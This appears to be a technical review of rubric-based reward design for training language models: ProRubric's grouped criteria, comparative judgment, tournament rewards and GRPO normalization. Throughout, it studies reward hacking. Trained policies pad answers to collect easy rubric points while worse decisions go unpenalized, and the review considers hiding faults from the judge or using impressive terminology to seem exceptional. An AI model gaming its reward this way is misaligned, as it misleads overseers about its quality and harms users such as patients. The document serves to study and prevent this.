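Before training, ProRubric has a language model sort each checklist, typically 20 to 30 criteria, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. In triage, for example, these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. During training, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per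 group. In idealized form, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a fault means avoiding it. A single failure makes the product zero, so the group earns nothing.

This changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Suppose four equally weighted criteria together carry 40% of the reward. Under a sum, becoming ten percentage points more likely to meet one of them always adds 0.01 to the average reward. Under grouping, a strong policy gains more than a weak one from the same improvement, because the reward also depends on meeting the other three. If the criteria are met independently, the gain is 0.005 for a policy that meets each of the other three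 half the time and 0.029 for one that meets each 90% of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, the kind of criteria that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on physician-agreed criteria, never used in training, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. To isolate the effect of aggregation, the researchers also trained policies on the original criteria, with the wording unchanged, and varied only how they combined the criteria into a reward.

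| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in ProRubric's groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and asking for one overall score recovered nearly 40%. Limiting the policy to shorter answers, or tripling the weights of critical criteria while cutting those of trivial ones, did much less, leaving appropriateness at 27.1 and 25.3 respectively. This is good evidence that how a reward combines criteria matters, separately from which criteria it includes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had attributed a similar reversal,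 in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, to missing criteria.

The evidence for ProRubric's particular design is weaker. The overall score did just as well in medicine and needed no rewriting. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, so strict all-or-nothing verdicts don't seem essential either. None of the methods that worked rewarded each criterion separately.

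ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while regrouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2. The researchers think that long lists of demanding scientific criteria overload the judge, and that the rewritten descriptions are easier to apply.

Even with the best of these rewards, the trained medical policy scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. This is partly because the untrained model tends to give cautious answers that skip most of the rubric's requirements, and partly because ProRubric adds the groups' scores together, so a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. Answers from the policy trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model.

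The measure of appropriateness is also imperfect, since a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. On answers that physicians had also graded, its agreement with a physician (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was close to the physicians' agreement with each other (0.65). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 between physicians), and these criteria matter most for telling excellent answers apart.

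### The case for keeping criteria separate

An overall score doesn't show the reasons behind it. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present a software framework that by default has the judge check each criterion in a separate request. They argue that this reduces the halo effect, where a good impression on one quality raises the scores for others. They also argue that separate verdicts let developers find out which criteria the judge applies unreliably, and show whoever is improving the system what went wrong.

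One of their tests illustrates the second argument. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a Gemini judge recognized 70% of the replies labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long. If the same judge gave one overall score, it would presumably miss excess length just as often, but nobody could tell from the score. Training on a weighted sum typically produces long, padded answers, and a judge can't use an override to lower the score for padding it doesn't detect.

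The experiment for the third argument had a small model review scientific papers using a vague one-line instruction. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria. After this one revision, the reviews' average rubric score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. An overall score of 0.47 would not have shown the second model what to change.

They also trained a policy on a weighted sum without making its answers longer. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to follow complex instructions from rubrics with about seven expert-selected criteria each. At the best checkpoint, its score on validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and its average answer was a third shorter. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose that checkpoint using the same prompts. Still, how much harm a weighted sum does seems to depend on the criteria. Extra material raises the score less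 when the criteria describe strict requirements of the task than when they form a medical checklist with many easy points.

A single 1–10 rating can also fail to separate the strongest answers. Rao and Callison-Burch note that model judges often favor one number and give tied whole-number ratings even when asked for decimals. If every strong answer gets a 9, the overall score can't rank them any better than a saturated checklist can, and a sum of 20 weighted criteria at least has many possible values.

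A more refined sum can break some of the remaining ties. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers can meet different criteria and still get the same total. They borrow a method from standardized testing that gives each question a difficulty and a "discrimination," a measure of how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Their reward estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. In the standard form of such models, though, the result is still a sum weighted by discrimination, so an answer can make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting others.

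The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. The family physicians in the 1999 study violated that assumption by not asking questions that students asked.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, seem to contradict the ProRubric results. They compared four ways of weighting and adding a judge's verdicts, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. With two judges, the resulting scores picked the preferred answer in 71.3% to 73.3% of pairs, and no method was consistently better. They conclude that aggregation adds little and that developers should work on the criteria instead.

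Both findings can hold for two reasons. All four methods were versions of a weighted average, without a veto or an overall score. More importantly, Qian and colleagues used this comparison only to evaluate existing answers. Those answers did not come from a model trained to exploit the scoring method, so few of them would have missed the crucial decision while collecting every easy point. Training on a sum makes such answers common. A developer who tests aggregation methods only on answers from before training could therefore badly underestimate how much the choice of method matters during training.

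### Can an upward override survive training?

A veto can only lower a reward. If the policy learns to hide a fatal fault from the judge, it gets only the score that the criteria would have given it anyway, which limits the damage. An upward override has no such limit, because it rewards anything that impresses the judge, including things that the rubric's writers never considered and would not have wanted.

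The exponential formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of 0.2 to any answer it thinks has some unlisted merit, and all answers would otherwise have equal rewards. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers get the bonus, but only three in four of those deserve it. With a penalty of 0.1 for departing from the starting model, answers with the bonus grow to 13% of the trained policy's output. With a penalty of 0.01, they make up nearly all of it. The formula multiplies deserved and undeserved bonuses by the same factor, so three in four are still deserved. With the smaller penalty, a policy that once wrote an exceptional answer 1.5% of the time would therefore write one about 75% of the time.

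That would be a very good result for a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, but it depends on the error rate staying the same. A fixed bonus is safer than a variable one because training favors the answers with the largest bonuses, and the judge is more likely to have overrated those. The policy may also find it easier to look exceptional, for example by using impressive terminology, than to be exceptional. ProRubric makes the same point about criteria. When a hard clinical decision and an easy reminder earn the same reward, the policy has no incentive to favor the decision.

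How much a policy could exploit such a bonus also depends on whether other judges would agree with the one awarding it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare answers without a rubric. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum in about 1% of the pairs where it reached a firm decision, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90%. At least one of these judges must be badly wrong about which answers are better, and a policy trained on that judge's preferences would learn its mistakes.

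No experiment here tests an upward override separately. The closest test is the overall score in the ProRubric study, where the judge could reward unlisted merit. Appropriateness still fell from 54.1 to 36.7 in 300 training steps. The judge may have followed the checklist too closely or given high scores too easily, and the result doesn't show which. The models were also small and still had much to learn from the listed criteria. A policy that already meets all of them would need an upward override more, but would also be better able to exploit it.

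A developer could limit the risk by making the bonus small and fixed, withholding it from any answer that fails a veto, and requiring judges from different model families to agree. The developer could also require the judges to name the merit they are rewarding, so that someone can check it. A merit that holds up can become an ordinary criterion. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent for faults when they studied suspiciously high-scoring answers and wrote new rules against the faults they found. Sadler argues that even experts can't put into words some of the qualities they recognize, so this wouldn't work for every kind of excellence.

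## Comparing two answers instead of scoring each

An examiner who can't describe or score the quality of an excellent script may still be able to say that it is better than another. In comparative judgment, examiners only choose the better of two scripts, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Some developers now train language models in a similar way, with a judge that compares two of the policy's answers instead of scoring each separately.

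### How choices become a scale

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone therefore treated the perceived quality of a sample as fluctuating around a typical value. The further apart two typical values are, the less often the fluctuations reverse their order, so the share of judgments that favor one sample tells us the distance between them. In the simplest version of his law, where all samples fluctuate equally and independently, this distance is

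$$S_1-S_2=\sqrt{2}\;x_{12}$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the winning share of judgments below it. If the first sample wins 76% of the time, $x_{12}$ is 0.71 and the distance is 1.0, which equals the standard deviation of one sample's fluctuations. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling."

Exam researchers mostly use a close relative, the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a formula that is easier to compute. If scripts A and B have scores $a$ and $b$, then

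$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

so the difference $a-b$ is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The same formula underlies chess ratings, the subject of a later section.

Suppose examiners compare each pair of three scripts 15 times:

| Script | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 12 | 22 | 1.39 |
| B | 5 | – | 10 | 15 | 0.69 |
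| C | 3 | 5 | – | 8 | 0 |

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. The computer then adjusts the other two scores until each script's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With the scores in the table, A should beat B two times in three and C four times in five, which gives 10 + 12 = 22 expected wins. Examiners don't have to compare every pair, because even if nobody had compared A with C, the other results would still imply odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 in A's favor.

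Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed in 2004 that such comparisons replace marking. His main argument, as recounted by Kimbell in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2021), is that examiners' personal standards cancel out. A lenient examiner and a strict one may disagree about whether two essays are thorough but still agree on which is more thorough. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), Pollitt adds that marking is little more than two centuries old, and that examiners before then presumably judged work as a whole.

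The method became practical once software could distribute the scripts. In a trial that Kimbell describes, 28 examiners made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software used adaptive pairing, choosing each pair based on earlier results. It tried to pair portfolios close enough in quality that one would win at odds of about 2 to 1, because comparing a very good portfolio with a very poor one provides almost no information.

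### The dispute over reliability

Comparative judgment usually appears very reliable. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, cite an overview of 16 exercises with reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.99. These figures estimate the share of the variation in the scripts' scores that reflects real differences rather than error, so 1 would be perfect. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 when 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays.

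Adaptive pairing can inflate these figures. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed in simulations that it can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. An example with 16 identical scripts shows how this might happen. The scripts go through four rounds, each pairing scripts with the same number of wins, and a coin toss decides every comparison. One script will finish with four wins and one with none. The lucky script's last win counts as a victory over a script that had also won three times, so the model gives the lucky script a very high score. Later rounds mostly pair it with other lucky scripts, so few comparisons test the supposed gap between the top and the bottom.

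The same thing seems to happen with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found a reliability of 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.70 without it. When examiners compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, reliability was 0.82. The scores from the non-adaptive study agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so adaptive pairing probably inflated the reliability figure. The company that ran the adaptive software later changed its algorithm. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that the bias may also affect the order of the scripts, and that current statistical corrections don't remove it. Making more comparisons is a safer way to improve accuracy. Earlier recommendations ranged from 5 to 25 per script, while *On the bias and stability of the results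 of comparative judgment* (2022) suggests 41.

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, raised a more basic objection. They suspected that the method works only because many examiners read each script. To test this, they used 150 English essays from an exam for 16-year-olds, which 17 examiners had each marked out of 40. For each pair of essays compared in a separate comparative judgment study, they took the marks one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then ran the usual statistical model on these artificial choices and checked how well the resulting scores matched the students' other results in English.

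| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English language coursework | Correlation with English literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's severity and spread | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| About 13 real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| About 13 artificial comparisons from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

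The artificial comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side did not noticeably improve the examiners' judgment. The benefit came from having more judgments and combining them well, which two adjusted marks achieved in less time. This is one study of one kind of essay, but it undermines the common claim that people are naturally better at comparing than at scoring. Kelly and colleagues found little evidence for that claim in the comparative judgment literature, and they note that Donald Laming, the psychologist most often cited for it, thought people were not very good at either.

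Comparative judgment corrects for some judges being more severe than others, but this matters much less in training. A single judge normally scores every answer to a prompt, so its severity affects them all alike and doesn't change which ones training favors. The examiners in this study used a 40-point scale well enough to separate most essays. If a judge instead gives all the good answers nearly the same score, comparing them directly may reveal differences that the scores don't show.

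### When scores bunch together

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, observed such bunching while training agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search) to plan trips and write research reports. As training made the answers more alike, a judge that scored each one separately put them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers.

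Such scores are less informative when more of their variation is noise. If noise and quality are both normally distributed and noise makes up half the variance within a group, the scores rank two random answers correctly 75% of the time. If noise makes up nine tenths of the variance, this falls to 60%. GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, usually divides rewards by their spread within the group, which magnifies the noise when the spread is small.

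*ArenaRL* replaces separate scores with a tournament among the answers to one prompt. In each match, the judge reads a rubric and two answers, along with the reasoning and tool calls behind each. It scores both answers, and the one with the higher score wins. The scores only have to be right relative to each other.

Comparing every pair of $N$ answers takes $N(N-1)/2$ matches, or 120 for 16 answers. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but if the two best answers meet in the first round, one of them finishes in the lower half. The researchers avoid this by seeding the answers, as tennis tournaments seed players. The policy writes a reference answer by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge compares each of the other answers with it, which takes $N-1$ matches and gives a provisional ranking. The first round then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second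 from bottom, and so on. The knockout takes another $N-1$ matches, so the total is $2N-2$, or 30 for 16 answers.

Answers eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last-place answer.

The researchers compared tournament formats by training a model on travel planning with groups of eight answers. They then measured how often its answers beat reference answers from strong commercial models, leaving out ties. Before this training, the model won 16.4% of the time.

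| Format | Matches for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every answer against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did nearly as well as the full schedule using half the matches. The 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the knockout did better on two of the five kinds of travel task.

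With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO, which scores each answer separately, ended at 16.4%, the same as before training. On writing tasks, measured on other benchmarks, *ArenaRL* averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from comparing. The judge in the GRPO runs used the same rubric but saw only the final answers, while the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls. That extra information could explain part of the difference, especially for agents that go wrong halfway through a task. One of the two judges in the final travel test had also supervised the training. But the judges' decisions matched people's 73.9% of the time.

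### One reference answer, or new criteria for each pair

Writing-Zero, a 2025 method for training models to write, needs only one comparison per answer. As Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Rubric System*, it picks one of the policy's own answers to the prompt at random and compares each of the others with it. Answers that beat this reference get a positive signal, and the rest get a negative one. The reference improves as the policy does, so the standard can't become too easy the way a fixed rubric can.

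But a random reference rarely separates the best answers from each other. In a group of 16, the best and second-best answers both beat any of the other 14, so the signal can distinguish between them only when one of the two is the reference, which happens one time in eight. Over many groups, the best answers still win more often than average ones, so training improves the policy, but the signal provides little information about what makes an answer outstanding rather than good.

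Jia and colleagues keep the reference answer and replace the simple win or loss with a graded score. Their judge first lists the ways in which two answers differ. It then writes weighted criteria for that particular pair, following a general set of instructions that they call a meta-rubric, and decides which answer is better on each criterion. The overall score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

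where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ runs from −2, if the first answer is much worse on it, to 2, if it is much better.

In the bicarbonate example, answer B accepted an impossible blood value and answer C corrected it, but the fixed rubric gave B the higher reward. A judge that writes criteria for this pair might notice the different values, even if nobody had foreseen that an answer could correct the question. It might then include "checks the base deficit against the patient's other results," with a weight of 5. If it gives C a 2 on that criterion, 0 on the explanation of partial correction (weight 4) and −1 on ease of reading (weight 1), C beats B by (10 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.9.

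As with an overall score, though, this works only if the judge realizes that C's correction is right.

In tests, the system predicted preferences better than existing reward models, networks trained to give each answer a single number. Replacing such a model with the system in training also produced better policies. Neither result shows whether comparing two answers works better than applying a good rubric to each.

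### The same judges, comparing and scoring

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested that more directly by giving the same judges both tasks. Two Gemini models judged 2,046 short descriptions of what happened to a simulated spacecraft as it tried to land, taken from 279 moments at various stages of training. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs directly, and ranked all the descriptions from the same moment. The simulator's reward determined the correct order. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly, with a tie counted as half right.

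| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank the whole group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two at a time | 65.2% | 66.0% |

On the pairs that the judges compared directly, comparing was more accurate than scoring by 8.2 percentage points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 for Flash. Flash, the stronger model, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions but worse at scoring them, because it used so little of the scale. It gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

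Ties explain much of the difference. Flash-Lite's scores were equal in 47% of pairs and Flash's in 50%, and each tie counts as half correct. We can calculate from these figures that when the scores differed, they gave the right order 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, not far below the accuracy of the rankings. The pairs with different scores were probably easier than average, so comparing may have had some advantage beyond avoiding ties, but a finer scoring scale might have achieved part of the same gain. That would fit with Benton and Gallacher's result, since their examiners marked out of 40.

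All the accuracies are low, partly because the simulator's reward depends on details the judges weren't told. For example, a craft at rest on both legs gets no landing bonus if its engines are still firing slightly.

Comparing helped most when the true difference between answers was large. It was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring on those pairs, but every method was close to chance on nearly equal ones. Comparisons may therefore do little to separate excellent answers, which are often nearly equal. When a judge gives two answers the same score, it may be able to detect a difference that the scores don't show, or it may be unable to tell which is better. Comparing helps only in the first case.

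Yu also trained policies on the weaker model's rankings, this time requiring the spacecraft to finish on the left half of the landing pad. Before training, the model chose the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs, but in the first five runs the spacecraft crashed every time. Early in training, nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds needed to tell which was closer to a safe landing. With speeds added, 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all attempts were successful landings, compared with 92% when the comparisons were always correct. The model still ordered nearly equal crashes correctly only 53% of the time.

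A developer should therefore test a judge on the kinds of pairs it will compare during training, which for a strong policy are two good answers to the same prompt. High accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones is weak evidence that the judge can do this harder task.

### Order, cycles and missing reasons

Model judges often favor whichever answer they read first. *ArenaRL* deals with this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and adding the scores. Suppose both answers deserve a 7, but the judge gives the first one it reads an extra point. Each answer gets 8 when it comes first and 7 when it comes second, so both total 15 and neither wins because of its position. The disadvantage is that this doubles the judging.

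Choosing the order at random takes no extra work and may be enough. Yu proves that if the order doesn't depend on the answers, a judge's bias toward one position adds noise but doesn't push training in a wrong direction on average. In simulated landings with about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, errors due to order reduced the policy's final score only from 262 to 250. When the same share of comparisons was reversed at random, including those between clearly unequal attempts, the score fell to 70. Order errors did less harm because a judge biased toward one position still gets many comparisons right in both orders.

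Human examiners may have a related problem with long scripts. They have to remember the first script while reading the second, and may end up comparing each with a standard in their heads, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Comparisons can also go in circles. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
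|---|---|---|---|
| P | best | middle | worst |
| Q | middle | worst | best |
| R | worst | best | middle |

Answers can beat each other in a circle, as when P beats Q on accuracy and clarity, Q beats R on accuracy and completeness, and R beats P on clarity and completeness. In a knockout among the three, the answer that sits out the first match always wins. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score if each won two thirds of its matches against one opponent and lost two thirds against the other. Equal scores may be fair, but they don't show that the judge had a clear preference in every pair. Adaptive pairing also relies on such circles being rare, because it uses A's win over B and B's win over C as evidence that A would beat C.

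Writing new criteria for each pair could make circles more common, since clarity might count heavily in one comparison and hardly at all in the next. A fixed weighted sum can't produce circles, because it places every answer on a single scale.

A bare choice, like an overall score, doesn't record the reasons behind it. Kelly and colleagues point out that a student who loses a university place would have little basis for an appeal, because more comparisons can't show that the examiners used acceptable criteria. Benton and Gallacher could at least check whether their examiners tended to choose longer essays, and they found that length was related to the scores in much the same way whether examiners compared essays or marked them.

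A developer can run similar checks on a judge, but only for habits that someone thinks to look for. The Open Rubric System preserves more information because it records a verdict on every criterion. But it uses a different list of criteria for each pair of answers, so counting how often the policy fails at a particular thing is harder than with a fixed checklist.

### Differences the judge cannot see

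Repeating a comparison can make a weak preference reliable if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. If it does so 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 comparisons will be right 85% of the time. At 50%, the majority will also be right 50% of the time, and at 40%, it will be right only 15% of the time. So if a judge tends to prefer answer B because it misses the impossible blood value, adding comparisons will make the majority more likely to be wrong.

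In practice, the gain at 60% would also be smaller, because 25 readings by one model share most of their mistakes, whereas 25 examiners have different knowledge and make partly different mistakes.

Judges can make this kind of error and still have high reliability. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which students and teachers separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The students' reliability was 0.893 and the teachers' was 0.874, but the students favored factual recall while the teachers favored scientific explanation. If only the students had judged, their reliability figure would not have shown that they were overlooking what the teachers valued most.

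## Grading on a curve and group-relative advantages

Another way to separate the best work is to keep the scores and grade them on a curve, which is called norm-referenced grading. Criterion-referenced grading instead compares each piece of work with a fixed standard, so every candidate can get the top grade. Rubrics are criterion-referenced, but the training method GRPO puts rubric rewards on a curve before the policy learns from them.

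### Percentiles for research grants

By 1996, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had been grading grant applications on a curve for over a decade. Panels of scientists rated each application from 1.0 (the best) to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, and NIH multiplied the average rating by 100. The *Report of the Committee on Rating of Grant Applications* (1996) found that scores kept drifting toward the better end of the scale and clustering in the "outstanding" range. The subcommittee that wrote it thought applications really had improved, but also that words like "outstanding" did little to hold reviewers to a standard.

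NIH (1996) reported that in some panels, all applications between the 10th and 20th percentiles scored within 5 to 8 points of each other, on a scale spanning 400 points. NIH funded only 10–25% of applications in most cases, so the funding cutoff often fell among closely scored applications.

Each application's percentile was its rank among those the same panel had reviewed in the current round and the previous two. If a panel became more generous to everyone, its percentiles would return to normal within three rounds. The subcommittee considered this protection against inflation the main advantage of percentiles, but it also described two drawbacks. Applications that scored 130 and 135 could get very different percentiles even though the difference in score meant nothing. And each panel's applications got about the same share of the funding, even if one panel reviewed much better science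 than another.

The subcommittee recommended standardizing each reviewer's ratings instead, by subtracting the reviewer's average from each rating and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. Unlike percentiles, which space all applications evenly, standardized scores keep the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

NIH kept the percentiles but moved to a nine-point rating scale in 2009. Rubinstein, Vancea and Guadagno explain that this raised concerns that reviewers had too few steps to separate the competitive half of the applications. The NIH Center for Scientific Review then tested half points in 39 panels. In each panel, 40–80% of the applications got a different score, but the rank order barely changed, and the first analyses found that the finer scale had little effect on how much scores bunched together.

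### The same formula in training

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, standardizes rewards with the formula that the subcommittee had recommended for reviewers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, had the policy write 64 answers to each question. The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy toward it (or away from it, if the number is negative), is

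$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

GRPO was designed to save computing power. PPO, the usual method at the time, trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Four small groups show what the formula does:

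| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Bunched at the top | 0.85, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Three good answers and a bad one | 0.20, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 | −1.73, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61 |
| All equal | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the spread-out group, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the best answer gets (0.8 − 0.5)/0.224 = 1.34. In the bunched group, the best answer is only 0.015 above the mean, but the standard deviation is 0.0112, so it also gets 1.34. The differences between the bunched scores are 20 times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so grading on a curve spreads these top scores as widely as those in the first group.

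The third group shows that this depends on the other answers in the group. One bad answer increases the standard deviation so much that the good ones get nearly equal advantages. Evenly spaced ranks, like those from the tournaments in the previous section, would still give the good answers clearly different advantages.

When all rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations such as *AgentMath*'s (2025) add a small constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

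### Stretching the judge's errors

Grading on a curve magnifies the judge's errors as much as real differences between answers. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the bicarbonate question, and 15 get full marks while the judge marks one criterion unmet in the other. That answer's advantage is −3.87, and each of the others gets 0.26. When only one criterion varies among the answers, its weight doesn't affect the advantages. A weight of 2 gives the same result as a weight of 5, because the weight changes the difference in scores and the standard deviation by the same factor. If the judge was wrong about that criterion, training pushes the policy strongly away from an answer that deserved full marks.

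We can also calculate how random noise grows in importance as answers become more alike. Suppose that when the judge scores the same answer repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.02:

| Standard deviation of true rewards | Share of variance due to noise | Standard deviation of advantages | Same, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1 | 0.028 |
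| 0.005 | 94% | 1 | 0.021 |

The division gives all three groups the same influence on the policy, although the last one contains almost no information about quality. The noise may even grow as answers converge. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of bunching in *ArenaRL* and argue that when a judge can't tell strong answers apart, it scores them more erratically and relies more on features like length.

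Random noise mainly slows training because it partly averages out over many prompts, but a judge's consistent preference does not average out. Suppose a judge adds 0.005 to the reward of longer answers. This hardly matters while true rewards differ by 0.2, but it can matter a great deal once the other differences have almost disappeared, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies it.

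NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes that panels still score applications, but that applicants and funding officials see only three categories: the top 25%, the next 25% and the rest. One reason is that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability." Another is that officials would have more room to weigh NIH's priorities.

A developer could apply the same principle by having the judge score some answers twice to see how much its scores for the same answer differ, then skipping any group whose rewards differ by no more than that. The policy would learn nothing from the skipped groups, which might be most of the groups near the top of the scale.

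### Leaving out the division

A less drastic option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right." In the first two example groups, the best answers would get advantages of 0.3 and 0.015, so the spread-out group would have 20 times as much influence as the bunched one.

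They proposed dropping the division for mathematics problems, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. On these problems, the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly, which they call a difficulty bias. The bias is limited because the rewards can only be 0 or 1. In a group of eight answers, the division multiplies differences by 2 if half are right and by about 3 if only one is wrong. Rubric rewards can differ by very small amounts, so the multiplier has no such limit. It is 4.5 in the spread-out group and 89 in the bunched one. The case for dropping the division is therefore stronger for rubric rewards than for mathematics problems.

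The experiments mostly support dropping the division by the standard deviation, though none of them used rubrics. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with Dr. GRPO and got similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which probably explains the shorter answers. Two other papers tested the division by the standard deviation separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that leaving it out improved how faithfully a Llama model expressed its uncertainty, by 0.06 on average.

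Leaving out the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ slows progress on prompts where answers rarely differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to $\sigma$, while Dr. GRPO's is proportional to $\sigma^2$. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dr. GRPO because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 for such rewards, so leaving out the division at least halves every update. Part of the gap may come from these smaller steps. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, whereas a real model can apply what it learns on one prompt to others.

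Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so with a rubric it doesn't magnify small differences between high-scoring replies. This is right if a difference of 0.03 in reward is unimportant. But on a nearly saturated rubric, 0.03 may be all that separates a good reply from an excellent one, and the policy will then learn that distinction slowly.

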